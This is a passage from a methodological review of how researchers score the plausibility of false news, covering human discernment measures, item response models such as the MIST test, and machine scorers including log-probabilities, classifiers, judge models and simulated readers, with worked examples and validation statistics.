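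The evidence that the video made people more suspicious is not strong. Tulin and colleagues found this effect by analysing over 7,000 answers as if they were independent, although each person gave eight. This can make a result look more certain than it is. When they instead calculated a response criterion for each person, the groups did not differ significantly.

Individual scores are also very rough with so few items. A person who accepts all four genuine items has a hit rate of 1, for which z is infinite, so Tulin and colleagues adjusted such rates by 0.01. After this adjustment, accepting four genuine items instead of three raises a person's d′ by 1.65, about 11 times the sample's average d′ of 0.15. The experiment found no sign that the lesson improved people's judgement, but it could easily have missed a small improvement.

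Specific advice may work better than general advice. Guo, Swire-Thompson and Hu (2025), in *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment*, asked 1,012 Americans to rate their belief in 40 headlines from 0 to 10. Half were false, with AI-generated pictures, and half were real, with real pictures. Before rating them, some participants read general tips, such as to be sceptical of sensational claims, and others read tips on recognising AI-generated images.

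| Advice | Average belief in false headlines | Average belief in real headlines | Median d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.35 | 4.90 | 0.25 |
| General tips | 3.84 | 4.42 | 0.30 |
| Tips on AI images | 3.62 | 4.40 | 0.40 |

The general tips lowered belief in both kinds of headline by about half a point and did not significantly improve d′, but the tips on AI images did. Looking only at the false headlines would have hidden this difference, because the average ratings of those headlines did not differ significantly between the two kinds of tips. The researchers caution that 40 headlines may be too few for a reliable d′, but the discernment gap also favoured the tips on AI images. Because those tips were about pictures, they may not help with text.

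### How people judge news in general

*Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 303 results from 67 publications, covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries. On average, people rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, a large difference. Among participants whose individual answers were available, about 80% rated true news higher on average.

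Pfänder and Altay also measured whether people make larger errors on true news or on false news. They subtracted the error on false news from the error on true news and called the result the scepticism bias. Suppose readers in one study accept 50% of true news and 20% of false news, while readers in another accept 80% and 50%. Both groups have a discernment gap of 30 points and a d′ of 0.84. But the scepticism bias is 30 points for the first group, which wrongly rejects half the true news, and −30 for the second, which wrongly accepts half the false news. The response criterion is 0.42 for the first group and −0.42 for the second.

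Across all the studies, people doubted true news somewhat more than they believed false news, a scepticism bias of 0.32 standard deviations. A low rating for a false statement may therefore partly reflect a general reluctance to believe news in experiments.

The bias was 0.51 in studies with four-point scales, 0.22 in those with yes-or-no answers and about zero in those with seven-point scales. These studies also differed in other ways, so the scale may not explain the variation in bias.

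The choice of false news may matter even more. Most studies took false stories from fact-checking websites, but three papers collected headlines soon after publication and had them checked at the time. People in these studies were worse at telling true from false and tended to believe too much. Pfänder and Altay also excluded most studies in which researchers had invented the false news, and only two of those they kept used AI to write it. Their averages therefore mostly describe falsehoods that people wrote and fact-checkers caught. Machine-written ones could be harder or easier to spot.

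### Item difficulty as a plausibility score

The discernment gap, d′ and AUC describe how well readers separate two sets of statements. To score a single false statement, researchers can use an item response model, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each reader and the difficulty of each item at the same time. In a common version, the chance that a reader judges a statement correctly is:

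P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the reader's ability and b is the statement's difficulty. When the two are equal, the reader has a 50% chance of being right. The number a measures how steeply this chance rises with ability. For a false statement, the right answer is "false", so a high b means even able readers often accept it, and b can therefore serve as the statement's plausibility score.

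Unlike an average, the difficulty b adjusts for the ability of the readers who rated the statement. Suppose half of a group of able readers (θ = 1) believe that Ostley will charge for entry to its library, and half of a group of weak readers (θ = −1) believe that the library will lend books only to horses. Counting believers gives both claims a score of 50%, but the model gives the claim about the charge a difficulty of 1 and the claim about horses a difficulty of −1. Researchers can place the two groups on the same scale only if both judge some of the same statements. Otherwise they can't tell whether a group did well because its readers were able or because its statements were easy.

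In *The Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST)*, Maertens, Götz and colleagues (2023) applied this method to false headlines written by GPT-2. They wanted to measure readers' skill, so they looked for headlines that distinguish good judges from poor ones. They had GPT-2 write thousands of headlines, discarded duplicates and clearly irrelevant ones, and then added real headlines from outlets rated high for accuracy and low for bias.

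| Step | Headlines left |
|---|---|
| Combine the GPT-2 headlines with the real ones | 413 |
| Keep those that at least three of four experts classified correctly | 289 |
| Keep those that at least two members of a three-person panel chose | 100 (44 false, 56 true) |
| Have 409 Americans judge them, and drop those that fit the statistical model poorly | 55 |
| Choose the best for a long and a short test, with equal numbers of true and false headlines | 20 and 8 |

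To choose the final items, Maertens and colleagues looked for a range of difficulties, a variety of topics and high values of a. They also added a minimum to the formula, assuming that even a reader with no ability has a 50% chance of guessing correctly. The chance of a correct answer becomes 0.5 + 0.5 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))), so a reader whose ability equals the item's difficulty is right 75% of the time.

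The ten false headlines in the long test range in difficulty from −1.30 to 0.53. One of them, which reports a link between eye colour and intelligence, has a = 2.00 and b = −0.55. The formula gives a reader of average ability (θ = 0) about an 88% chance of recognising it as false. The hardest headline, which claims that officials manipulated stock prices, has a = 3.50 and b = 0.53, and the same reader has only about a 57% chance of recognising it as false.

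The test works fairly well as a measure of readers. Scores correlated at 0.58 both with performance on a separate set of true and false claims about COVID-19 and with scores on the same test about eight months later. The test has several limitations as a source of plausibility scores for machine-written falsehoods.

The selection removed the falsehoods most useful for measuring plausibility, because a false headline that fooled two of the four experts was dropped before any ordinary reader saw it. The guessing minimum has a similar effect, because under the formula no reader can do worse than chance on any headline. A falsehood that 80% of readers believe does not fit this model, however high its difficulty. The difficulties of the remaining headlines therefore can't show how plausible GPT-2's false headlines were in general.

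Some of the labels may also be wrong. The answer key classed headlines as false or real by their source, so a GPT-2 headline that happened to be true would be labelled false. The main safeguard against this was the experts' agreement, but it is hard to be certain that a claim as vague as the one about stock prices is false.

A reader can do well on false headlines by calling every headline false, so Maertens and colleagues score true and false news separately. They gave the eight-item test to 421 players of Bad News before and after the game. On average, players recognised 0.28 more of the four false headlines after the game but 0.17 fewer of the four true ones. The net gain of 0.11 was not statistically significant. If researchers fitted an item response model to the false headlines alone, much of this extra suspicion would look like extra ability. A study can therefore correct a false statement's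 difficulty for who rated it only if it also measures how readily those people reject true statements.

### Few ratings, different readers and uneven mixes

If half of all readers would believe a claim, the share who believe it in a random sample of ten will typically be off by about 16 percentage points. The typical error falls to 5 points with 100 readers and 2.5 with 400. An item response model estimates more quantities from the same answers, and Maertens and colleagues cite a common recommendation of at least 300 people for developing a test.

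Having many readers does not make up for having few statements. In one study of the game Bad News, 1,002 people in India improved at telling true headlines from false ones, unlike players in most other studies. They had judged only two true and six false headlines before the game, and a different set of the same size afterwards, so the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the test with 150 Indian participants, about half of whom saw the two sets in reverse order. The average AUC was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after. Participants who saw the sets in the original order didn't improve either, so an easier second set can't fully explain the earlier result. Testing more headlines would give a better idea of whether the game works.

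An average can also hide differences between groups of readers. If 70% of the Ostley council's opponents and 30% of its supporters believe that it will charge for the library, an average of 50% describes neither group. Pfänder and Altay found this kind of difference for political news. People could tell true news from false about equally well whether or not it suited their politics, but they were much more sceptical of news that didn't (a scepticism bias of 0.58, compared with −0.20 for news that did). *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* therefore measures "myside bias", the tendency to accept claims that favour one's own side, separately from the ability to recognise the truth and the general threshold for accepting claims.

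An item response model with a single difficulty per statement does not allow for a statement being harder for one group than for another of equal ability. In *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence*, whether an item suited a person's ideology helped predict whether they judged it correctly, even after accounting for the item's difficulty and the person's ability to tell true from false. Researchers can check for such differences by comparing people of equal ability from different groups. Maertens and colleagues made this comparison for gender and political ideology and found no differences, though 409 readers may be too few to reveal small ones.

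The model also assumes that a single ability covers all the false statements. When Maertens and colleagues analysed their 100 headlines with another method, the false ones split into two groups, one mostly about science and left-wing people and the other about conspiracies. A reader may be good at rejecting one kind and poor at rejecting the other, so difficulties may not be comparable between the two groups. Researchers also cannot assume that difficulties carry over to another country. *Trust in institutions and misinformation susceptibility both independently explain vaccine skepticism* uses a Dutch test with 12 headlines, a set that differs somewhat from the English ones.

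The mix of true and false statements matters most for the simplest score, the percentage of correct answers. On a test with six false headlines and two true ones, a person who calls everything false scores 75%. Hit and false-alarm rates avoid this problem because researchers calculate them separately for true and false statements, but they don't show how many mistakes people would make in daily life, where most news is true.

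If half the statements were false, the readers in the warning example would get 60% of answers right both before and after the warning. Suppose instead that only 50 of every 1,000 news items they see are false. Before the warning, they would believe 30 of the false items and reject 190 of the true ones, making 220 mistakes. After it, they would believe only 20 of the false items but reject 380 of the true ones, making 400 mistakes.

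## Machine scorers: text probability, classifiers, judge models and simulated readers

Scoring a statement reliably can take hundreds of readers, so researchers with thousands of statements often score them with a program instead. Most of these programs fall into four kinds.

| Scorer | What goes in | What the program computes | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text probability | A statement | How predictable each word is from the words before it | An average log-probability |
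| Trained classifier | A statement or article | How closely it resembles examples labelled true or false | A number from 0 to 1 |
| Judge model | A text, a question and a rating scale | An answer to the question | A rating |
| Simulated readers | The same, plus a profile for each reader | One answer per profile | A spread of ratings |

Researchers can ask judge models and simulated readers directly whether a statement is believable, though the answers may be wrong. Scoring a statement with text probability or a classifier involves no question about readers.

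### Text probability

A language model generates text by estimating how likely every possible next word is. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or parts of words.) Researchers can use the same estimates to score a finished statement. They take the logarithm of each word's probability, given the words before it, and average the results:

score = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

Here p₁ is the probability of the first word, p₂ is the probability of the second, and n is the number of words. The score is never above 0, and a score closer to 0 means more predictable text. Averaging keeps long statements from scoring low just for being long. If every word has a probability of 0.2, the logarithms add up to −16.1 for ten words and −32.2 for twenty, but the average is −1.61 for both.

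Suppose a model assigns these probabilities to the words that follow "Wombats":

| Statement | "produce" | Next word | "droppings" | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wombats produce round droppings. (false) | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.5 | −3.30 |
| Wombats produce cube-shaped droppings. (true) | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 0.5 | −4.61 |

The false statement scores higher because the score measures how expected the wording is, and "round" is the more expected word. For the same reason, a fluent false statement made of familiar phrases scores higher than a surprising true one. This may be acceptable in a plausibility score, since a reader who knows nothing about wombats would probably choose "round" too.

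But wording can be unexpected for reasons unrelated to plausibility. Kauf, Chersoni and colleagues note in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (2024) that rare words lower the score even when the event described is ordinary. People also write more about unusual things than about obvious ones. A model trained on many articles about the oddity of wombat droppings might therefore give "cube-shaped" the higher probability.

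Kauf and colleagues limited these problems by comparing pairs of nearly identical sentences. They summed the log-probabilities instead of averaging them, which matters little when the sentences are about the same length. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of three 7-billion-parameter models and counted how often the more plausible sentence scored higher.

| Less plausible sentence in the pair | Models | People |
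|---|---|---|
| Impossible: "The laptop bought the teacher." | 93–97% | 100% |
| Unusual object: "The actor won the battle." | 91–93% | 99% |
| Unlikely roles: "The boy tutored the nanny." | 71–82% | 95% |

The models did worst on sentences that describe something unlikely but possible, like the one about the nanny. Convincing falsehoods usually describe something possible too, so the score would probably be less useful for them than the results for impossible events suggest.

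A text's average probability can also hide an implausible detail, especially when the text is long. In a second experiment, Kauf and colleagues used sentences such as one about a girl with a little beak and a bright yellow tail. This makes sense if the previous sentence says that she dressed up as a canary, but not if it says only that she was a cute child. The models gave the word "beak" a higher probability after the helpful sentence in 90–99% of cases, but they gave the whole sentence a higher probability in only 76–84%. Once "beak" had appeared, the yellow tail was no longer very improbable. In a news article, one absurd detail among hundreds of ordinary words would affect the average even less.

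The method also requires access to a model's word probabilities, which developers increasingly restrict for newer models.

### Classifiers trained on true and false statements

A classifier converts a text into a list of numbers, combines them into a single number z, and turns z into a score between 0 and 1:

s = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Training moves the classifier's score, s, towards 1 for examples labelled true and towards 0 for examples labelled false. The score's meaning therefore depends on the labels.

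*Vera* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents a classifier of the same name for commonsense statements, trained on about 7 million statements labelled correct or incorrect. About 6 million came from two databases of general knowledge, and a program made the false ones by replacing the subject of a true statement with a random one. About 400,000 more came from 19 collections of test questions, with one statement for each possible answer. The researchers also used a small language model to write extra wrong answers, and kept only improbable ones to avoid labelling a correct answer as wrong. This probably removed many of the most plausible falsehoods.

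The model was trained to label each statement correctly, to score the right answer to a question above the wrong ones, and to represent statements with the same label similarly. Early versions were overconfident, so Liu and colleagues divided z by a constant to bring the scores closer to the actual frequency of correct statements. For example, about 80% of statements with a score of 0.8 should be correct. On the main tests, the average gap between scores and frequencies was at most 3 percentage points.

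Vera's accuracy was about 86% on tests related to its training questions, and 82% and 83% on two groups of other tests. The researchers also collected 27 commonsense errors by ChatGPT and wrote corrected versions. Vera flagged 20 of the errors and two of the corrections. It did poorly when statements were reworded or negated. For example, it gave a probability of 0.86 to the claim that a lunar eclipse can follow a solar eclipse the next day, and 0.48 to the claim that this is impossible. Exactly one of these claims is correct, so the probabilities should add up to 1, not 1.34.

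Vera's labels record whether a statement is correct, not whether people believe it, although Liu and colleagues call the output a plausibility score. A perfect version of Vera would give every false statement a score of 0, even one that fooled many people. Vera can measure how plausible falsehoods are only if it makes the same mistakes as readers, and the tests of correctness don't measure whether it does. Its designers also excluded encyclopedic facts and warned that it scores even statements outside its scope. It would score the claim that Ostley will charge for its library, but common sense can't settle whether the claim is true.

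*Wrong Answers Can Also Be Useful* (Mozafari, Abdallah and colleagues, 2025) separates plausibility from correctness by scoring only wrong answers. For example, New York is a more plausible capital of the United States than Memphis, though both are wrong. The paper's dataset, PlausibleQA, contains 10,000 factual questions with ten wrong answers each. Researchers could use it to train a classifier.

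The language model Llama-3.3-70B wrote the answers and scored each from 0 to 100, often in multiples of five. To check these scores, the researchers also had the model choose which answer in a pair was more likely to be correct. They turned the choices into scores with statistical models such as the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a strength. An answer with strength a should beat one with strength b in a share a / (a + b) of their comparisons, so an answer with strength 3 should beat one with strength 1 three times out of four. The scores from comparisons correlated with the direct scores at 0.62 to 0.65, so the two methods often ranked answers differently.

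Six people checked a sample of 500 pairs, with three judging each pair. Their majority choice matched the model's in 79% of cases, ranging from 87% for easy items to 69% for hard ones. Guessing would give 50%. But the people had seen the correct answer and could look up anything unfamiliar. The model's instructions also included the correct answer and told it to assume it didn't know that answer. The people and the model may therefore have agreed because both picked the wrong answer that was closer to the right one. Someone who doesn't know the right answer might choose differently.

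In another check, five language models were worse at rejecting wrong answers with high scores than those with low scores. The scores thus predict which wrong answers are harder for other models to reject, but the check doesn't show that people would also find them harder to reject.

### How news classifiers learn publishers and style

Classifiers trained on real and fake news use the same kind of score, which researchers usually read as the probability that an article is real. The training doesn't specify which features make an article true, so the classifier can use any feature that happens to separate the two groups.

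Suppose all the true articles in a training set come from the fictional *Ostley Gazette*, which starts every article with the town's name, and all the false ones come from a website that uses many exclamation marks. A classifier could label almost every article correctly from these features alone. It would give a high truth score to an error in the *Gazette* and a low one to an accurate post with many exclamation marks. Testing it on more articles from the same two sources wouldn't reveal the problem, because the shortcut would still work. A better test uses publishers and topics that were absent from the training data. Srba and colleagues report that fake-news detectors often do poorly on unfamiliar data, new topics and new ways of creating false information.

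Style can give some information about whether a text is true. Srba and colleagues describe research by Grieve and Woodfield on Jayson Blair, a *New York Times* reporter who invented news. His false stories were less dense with information and less confident in tone than his true ones, and the difference can't be due to the author or newspaper, since both were the same. However, the research covers only one reporter, and the suggested causes are the pressure to invent news and the lack of facts to draw on. A language model can easily produce confident, specific details without any facts, so the same clues may not work for machine-written text.

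The proportion of false articles in the training set also affects what a score means. If half the training articles were false, a score of 0.5 means the article's features are equally common in true and false articles. In a news feed where 95% of articles are true, an article with those features has a 95% chance of being true. Reading the score directly as a probability would put that chance at 50%.

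### Judge models

A judge model rates a text according to written instructions, called a rubric. Researchers give it the text, a question and the permitted answers. They don't need training examples, and they can measure a different property by changing the question.

Researchers can ask a judge model to answer as a reader, rating how likely a statement is to be true, or as an analyst, estimating how likely other people would think it is. The two ratings can differ greatly for common misconceptions, such as the myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from Earth orbit. A model trained on many corrections of the myth should rate it low as a reader, but an accurate estimate of what the public believes might be high. A model that gets better at recognising falsehoods can therefore become a worse stand-in for readers, unless it can also predict what less informed people would think.

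Ratings can also depend heavily on the wording and format of the question. Kauf and colleagues asked one version of Mistral which of two sentences was more plausible, and it chose correctly for 84% of the pairs about people in likely and unlikely roles. When they had it rate each sentence from 1 to 7 instead, the more plausible sentence got the higher rating in only 61% of the pairs. The other two models were at chance with every question. These were small models from 2023, but the problem persists in larger models. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* tested six models with 24 to 235 billion parameters and found that their agreement with experts varied substantially with the task, the criterion and the instructions.

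*Disinformation Capabilities of Large Language Models* gives an early example of judging false news automatically. The researchers had GPT-4 answer the same six questions that people had answered about each text, with a separate request for each question. The correlation between GPT-4's ratings and the average human rating ranged from 0.35 to 0.71, depending on the question, while the correlation between two people's ratings ranged from 0.57 to 0.85. GPT-4 generally gave higher ratings than people, and it sometimes confused arguments for a claim with arguments against it.

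Despite this, GPT-4 and the human raters largely agreed on which language models were most and least willing to support false narratives. Averaging partly cancels random errors. With 120 texts per model, independent errors of typically one point per text would shrink to about 0.09 in the average. A tendency to rate everything too high doesn't cancel out, but it leaves the ranking intact if it affects all models equally. The researchers concluded that GPT-4 could help to assess models but was unreliable for individual texts. Since none of the six questions covered belief, even perfect agreement between GPT-4 and the human raters would not have validated a plausibility score.

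### Panels of judges

Researchers can also average the ratings of several judges, but this helps only to the extent that the judges make different mistakes. If their errors are equally large and any two judges' errors correlate at r, averaging k judges multiplies the typical error by:

√(r + (1 − r) / k)

Averaging the scores of three judges reduces the typical error to 58% of a single judge's if their errors are unrelated. If the errors correlate at 0.6, it falls only to 86%, and adding more judges can't bring it below 77%. Models that learned from similar text may well share many errors.

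*Evaluation of LLM Vulnerabilities to Being Misused for Personalized Disinformation Generation* (Zugecova, Macko and colleagues, 2024) used a panel of GPT-4o, Gemma-2-27b and Llama-3.1-70B as judges, partly because language models tend to rate their own output too highly. Each judge rated from 0 to 3 how well a text addressed its intended audience, such as students or parents, and the researchers averaged the three ratings.

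Five members of the research team rated 109 of the texts using the same question. The panel's average correlated with theirs at 0.76, while the correlation between individual people averaged 0.62. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since averaging removes some of the noise in individual ratings. The researchers also chose the texts to cover GPT-4o's scores evenly, which probably raised the correlation because very different texts are easier to rank than similar ones.

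Agreement was much better at the ends of the scale. When a judge gave a 0 or a 3, at least one of the five people had given the same rating in 88–100% of cases, compared with less than 56% for ratings of 1 and 2. The scale may be partly responsible, because its middle ratings described different kinds of fault. A 1 meant that the text was only slightly personalised, while a 2 meant that the personalisation was illogical or forced.

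None of these ratings measures believability. A notice about the Ostley library could address parents well by discussing story time and pushchairs, yet make a claim no parent would believe. Zugecova and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how persuasive the intended audiences would find the texts.

Adding more questions to the rubric doesn't guarantee that a panel of judge models will measure more qualities. In *Systematic assessment of text summarization methods for biomedical literature*, three judge models rated 80 summaries for coherence, fluency, relevance and consistency. The panel's ratings correlated with experts' ratings of the same quality at 0.87 on average, and with their ratings of the other qualities at 0.85, so the panel in effect gave one overall score four times. This is not necessarily a flaw in the judge models, because the experts' ratings of the four qualities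 may also have been closely related. A researcher who asks a panel to rate plausibility and fluency separately should still check whether the two scores ever differ. Otherwise, the panel may rate a well-written falsehood as more plausible than readers would find it.

### Similar verdicts by different routes

Judge models can also react to information outside the claim. In the labelling experiment described earlier, Sun and colleagues found that judge models, like people, preferred content labelled as human-written, so labels need as much care with judge models as with human readers.

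Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, asked six language models to classify 2,286 news outlets as reliable or unreliable from the text of their homepages. They compared the results with ratings by NewsGuard, an organisation whose experts assess news sites. The models recognised 85–97% of the unreliable outlets, but two of them misclassified about a third of the reliable ones. Reliable right-leaning outlets were misclassified more often than reliable outlets in the centre or on the left. The researchers suggest that political language and misinformation often occur together in training data, so the models may treat one as a sign of the other.

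Gemini did fairly well even when it received only an outlet's web address. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that were correct with the share of cases it found, was 0.78, compared with 0.86 when it also had the homepage. Much of its performance could therefore come from associations with the outlet's name. People use reputation too, but a judge that relies on it may not help much with an anonymous claim.

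In a smaller experiment, 50 people and a set of programs based on Gemini assessed Italian news outlets by the same procedure. They chose and ranked five of six criteria, looked at the homepage and up to two articles, and gave a verdict. On the 27 outlets that both groups could assess, the programs identified every outlet that NewsGuard considered unreliable, but did poorly on the reliable ones. The people's verdicts had almost no relation to NewsGuard's. The programs rated as unreliable 77% of the outlets that people considered reliable.

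Both the models and the people usually ranked factual accuracy first. After that, the models put more weight on whether a site disclosed its owners, while the people put more weight on manipulative language and professional writing. Loru and colleagues argue that people reason about content whereas models rely on statistical associations. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the different priorities, because the experiment shows which criteria each group selected but doesn't directly show how either reached its verdicts. Participants also rated outlets, not individual claims. But the difference in priorities matters for plausibility scoring, because a judge model can agree with experts and still be a poor guide to what ordinary readers believe.

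### Simulated readers

A single judge model doesn't show how much readers would disagree. Simulated readers with different profiles can provide an estimate. A profile might include age, education, political views and knowledge of the topic.

One way to make profiles is to copy the answers of real survey respondents, one profile per respondent. This preserves connections between traits, such as age and trust in newspapers. Another way is to assign the traits directly, which makes it easier to include enough profiles of each kind but may produce unrealistic combinations.

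Researchers can weight the results by each group's share of a particular population. If 70% of simulated opponents of the Ostley council and 30% of simulated supporters believe the claim about the library, the weighted estimate depends on how many of each live in the town. With opponents making up a quarter of the town and supporters the rest, it is 0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 30%, or 40%. A judge model that returns only one overall rating doesn't provide the separate figures needed for this calculation.

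However, all the simulated readers may share the errors of the model behind them. By the formula for panels, if the errors correlate at 0.6, even the 2,058 simulated readers in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* would have a typical error only 23% smaller than a single reader's. Researchers can check whether the profiles matter by having the model answer several times with the same profile. If those answers vary as much as answers from different profiles, the simulated readers add little beyond asking one judge many times.

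*Trust in Information in the Age of Generative AI*, a bachelor's thesis by Drohomirecki (2026), used simulated readers to represent young adults. Drohomirecki assigned them levels of trust in AI, understanding of AI, and knowledge of subjects such as science and geography. The 80 test statements were split evenly between true and false. Half came from FEVER, a collection of claims based on Wikipedia, and ChatGPT wrote the rest in a similar style. ChatGPT supplied the myth about the Great Wall as a true statement, but Drohomirecki caught it in a manual check and replaced it.

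The simulated readers judged whether each statement was true and rated their confidence and the statement's trustworthiness from 1 to 7. They were no worse at recognising machine-written falsehoods than human-written ones. Without labels showing who had written each statement, they rated machine-written statements as more trustworthy than human-written ones. With labels, these ratings fell for machine-written statements and rose for human-written ones.

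The study's design limits how far these results can be trusted. Drohomirecki calculated that he needed 486 participants and created 500 simulated readers, but each saw only five randomly chosen statements. The analysis included only the 124 readers who happened to see all four types of statement (true or false, written by a human or a machine). Showing every reader at least one statement of each type would have kept all 500 in the analysis.

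There were also no human participants for comparison. The effect of the labels resembles what Sun and colleagues found in people, but they also found it in judge models without profiles, so the simulated readers may have reproduced a bias of the underlying model rather than the attitudes of young adults. Drohomirecki notes that in earlier research on simulated participants, language models reproduced some patterns in human surveys and behaviour but did worse when researchers slightly changed familiar psychological tasks. He treats his simulation as a way to explore possible patterns and try out a method, and recommends repeating the experiment with people.

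## Testing machine scores against readers

A machine scorer can stand in for readers only if its scores agree with theirs, a property called proxy validity. To test this, researchers have readers and the scorer rate the same texts. The scorer should match the readers' average score, rank the texts in the same order, and give high and low scores for the same reasons. It can do well on one of these and badly on the others.

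### Level, order and reasons

Mean bias is the scorer's average score minus the readers' average rating, so a negative value means that the scorer is harsher than readers.

Spearman correlation compares only the order. It replaces each score with its rank and measures how well the two sets of ranks match. If there are no ties, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a text's two ranks, and n is the number of texts. The result is 1 if the two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

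Krippendorff's alpha measures how closely the ratings themselves agree, and it works for any number of raters:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

For ratings on a numerical scale, Dₒ is the average squared difference between ratings of the same text. Dₑ is the same average over all pairs of ratings in the data, whichever texts they belong to. Alpha is 1 if all ratings of each text are identical, and about 0 if they agree no better than shuffled ratings would.

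Suppose readers and three judge models rate five false notices about Ostley on a seven-point scale:

| | Ratings of the five notices | Mean bias | Spearman correlation | Alpha with readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers' average | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | | | |
| Judge A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | −1 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| Judge B | 4, 2, 3, 6, 5 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| Judge C | 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 | 0 | −1.0 | −0.80 |

Judge A puts the notices in the right order but rates each one a point too low. Its Dₒ is therefore 1, and since Dₑ is 5, alpha is 0.80. Judge C has no mean bias, but it rates the least plausible notice highest.

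An error in level matters most when researchers report the share of texts above a threshold. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, Lyu and Thompson (2026) compared scores from 33 judge set-ups with 4,501 ratings that American workers gave to AI responses to tasks from their own occupations. A rating of 7 or more out of 9 meant that a response was usable without edits. When a worker rated one response above another, 25 of the set-ups agreed on the order at least 60% of the time, counting ties as half (guessing would give 50%). But their estimates of the share of usable responses ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%, while the workers' own figure was 61.1%. One set-up had a mean bias of just 0.12 points but put the share at about 78%, because its scores were bunched near the threshold. A study that uses a judge model to estimate what share of falsehoods readers would believe could make the same kind of error.

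A machine judge and human readers can rank articles in the same order for different reasons. If the emotional articles in a test are also the badly argued ones, a judge that marks down emotion will produce the same ranking as readers who mark down bad arguments. The two will disagree on a calm article with a bad argument. To compare their reasons, researchers can measure features of each text, such as how logical or emotional it is, and estimate how the judge's and readers' ratings change with each feature.

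### An audit of disinformation judges

*Beyond Surface Judgments* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) made all three comparisons for disinformation written by language models. The study used eight of the most capable language models as judges. It had 290 articles and 2,043 paired human ratings of credibility and willingness to share, about seven per article.

The judges were typically harsher than readers, and their ranking of individual articles matched readers' rankings only weakly. They gave more weight to logical rigour than readers did and penalised emotional intensity more strongly. They also agreed far more with one another than with readers. Xu and colleagues conclude that agreement among judges is not evidence that they can predict how readers respond.

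If these results hold generally, a risk assessment that relies on judge models will tend to underestimate how credible readers find disinformation, especially when it is emotional and loosely argued.

Judges are often harsh in other fields too. In the study by Lyu and Thompson, 29 of the 33 set-ups scored responses lower on average than workers did, and the median bias was −1.18 points on the nine-point scale. The harshest, Claude Opus 4.7, averaged 3.23 points below the workers. But four set-ups were more generous than people, as was GPT-4 in the 2023 study of disinformation capabilities. Researchers therefore can't correct for harshness by adding a standard amount to every judge's scores.

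It is unclear why automatic judges score more harshly than people. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two kinds of automatic judge made many of the same errors, including giving lower ratings than people did. It lists several possible causes, including an overly literal reading of the instructions, similar training and a tendency to avoid top marks, but its data can't distinguish between them. Automatic judges of false news may also notice errors that readers miss.

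An experiment on logical fallacies only partly supports the idea that judges care more about logic. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 Americans and three language models to rate the logical accuracy of news comments from 1 to 5. Half the comments contained a fallacy. Participants saw the same comments with different labels, such as "written by human", or with no label.

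| Scorer | Comments with a fallacy | Comments without a fallacy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, no label | 2.40 | 3.84 | 1.44 |
| People, label "written by human" | 3.35 | 3.84 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.68 | 3.38 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.35 | 3.59 | 1.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.19 | 2.85 | 0.66 |

(The figure of 3.84 is people's average across all the labels, which hardly affected their ratings of sound comments.)

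Overall, the models rated fallacious comments lower than people did, but people who saw no label distinguished fallacious comments from sound ones better than any of the models. Claude gave low ratings to both kinds of comment, so its low ratings of fallacious ones don't by themselves show sensitivity to logic. The participants had just read an introduction to fallacies and were asked explicitly about logic. People deciding whether to believe an article may pay much less attention to its reasoning.

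The labels in the experiment strongly affected people but hardly affected the models, which is another difference in their reasons. This conflicts with the labelling experiment by Sun, Wu and colleagues, in which judge models preferred content labelled as human-written. Nahar and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the task and the model. A researcher using a judge to predict how readers respond to labelled content would have to test that judge on that task.

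### How much noisy ratings can explain

A weak correlation between a judge's scores and readers' ratings can result from noise in the ratings. An average from seven people only roughly measures what readers in general think of an article, and another seven would give a somewhat different average. Even a perfect scorer would therefore not match the seven readers' average exactly.

The size of this problem depends on how well readers agree. Let r be the reliability of a single reader, meaning the correlation to expect between the ratings of two randomly chosen readers. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k readers:

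R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

R is the correlation to expect between the averages of two separate groups of k readers. A scorer that perfectly predicted what readers in general think of each article would correlate with the average of k readers at √R, called the noise ceiling. Dividing an observed correlation by the ceiling estimates what the correlation would be without noise in the ratings. *SCRIBE* (2026) used this method on 323 items with eight ratings each. It also estimated the ceiling by splitting the raters into two halves and comparing their averages, and the two estimates differed by at most 0.005.

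Suppose a single reader's reliability is 0.2. With seven readers per article, R is 1.4 / 2.2, or 0.64, and the ceiling is 0.80. If a judge's observed correlation with the readers' average is 0.45, the corrected correlation is 0.45 / 0.80, or about 0.56. The table shows the results the same judge would get with other numbers of readers.

| Readers per article | Reliability of their average | Noise ceiling | Observed correlation for a judge whose corrected correlation is 0.56 |
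|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| 7 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.51 |

In this example, noise explains the gap between 0.45 and 0.56, but not the larger gap between 0.56 and 1. If readers agreed much less, noise could explain most of the gap between 0.45 and 1. With a single-reader reliability of 0.05, the ceiling for seven readers would be 0.52, and correcting a correlation of 0.45 for noise would raise it to 0.87. A reported correlation is therefore hard to interpret without the readers' reliability.

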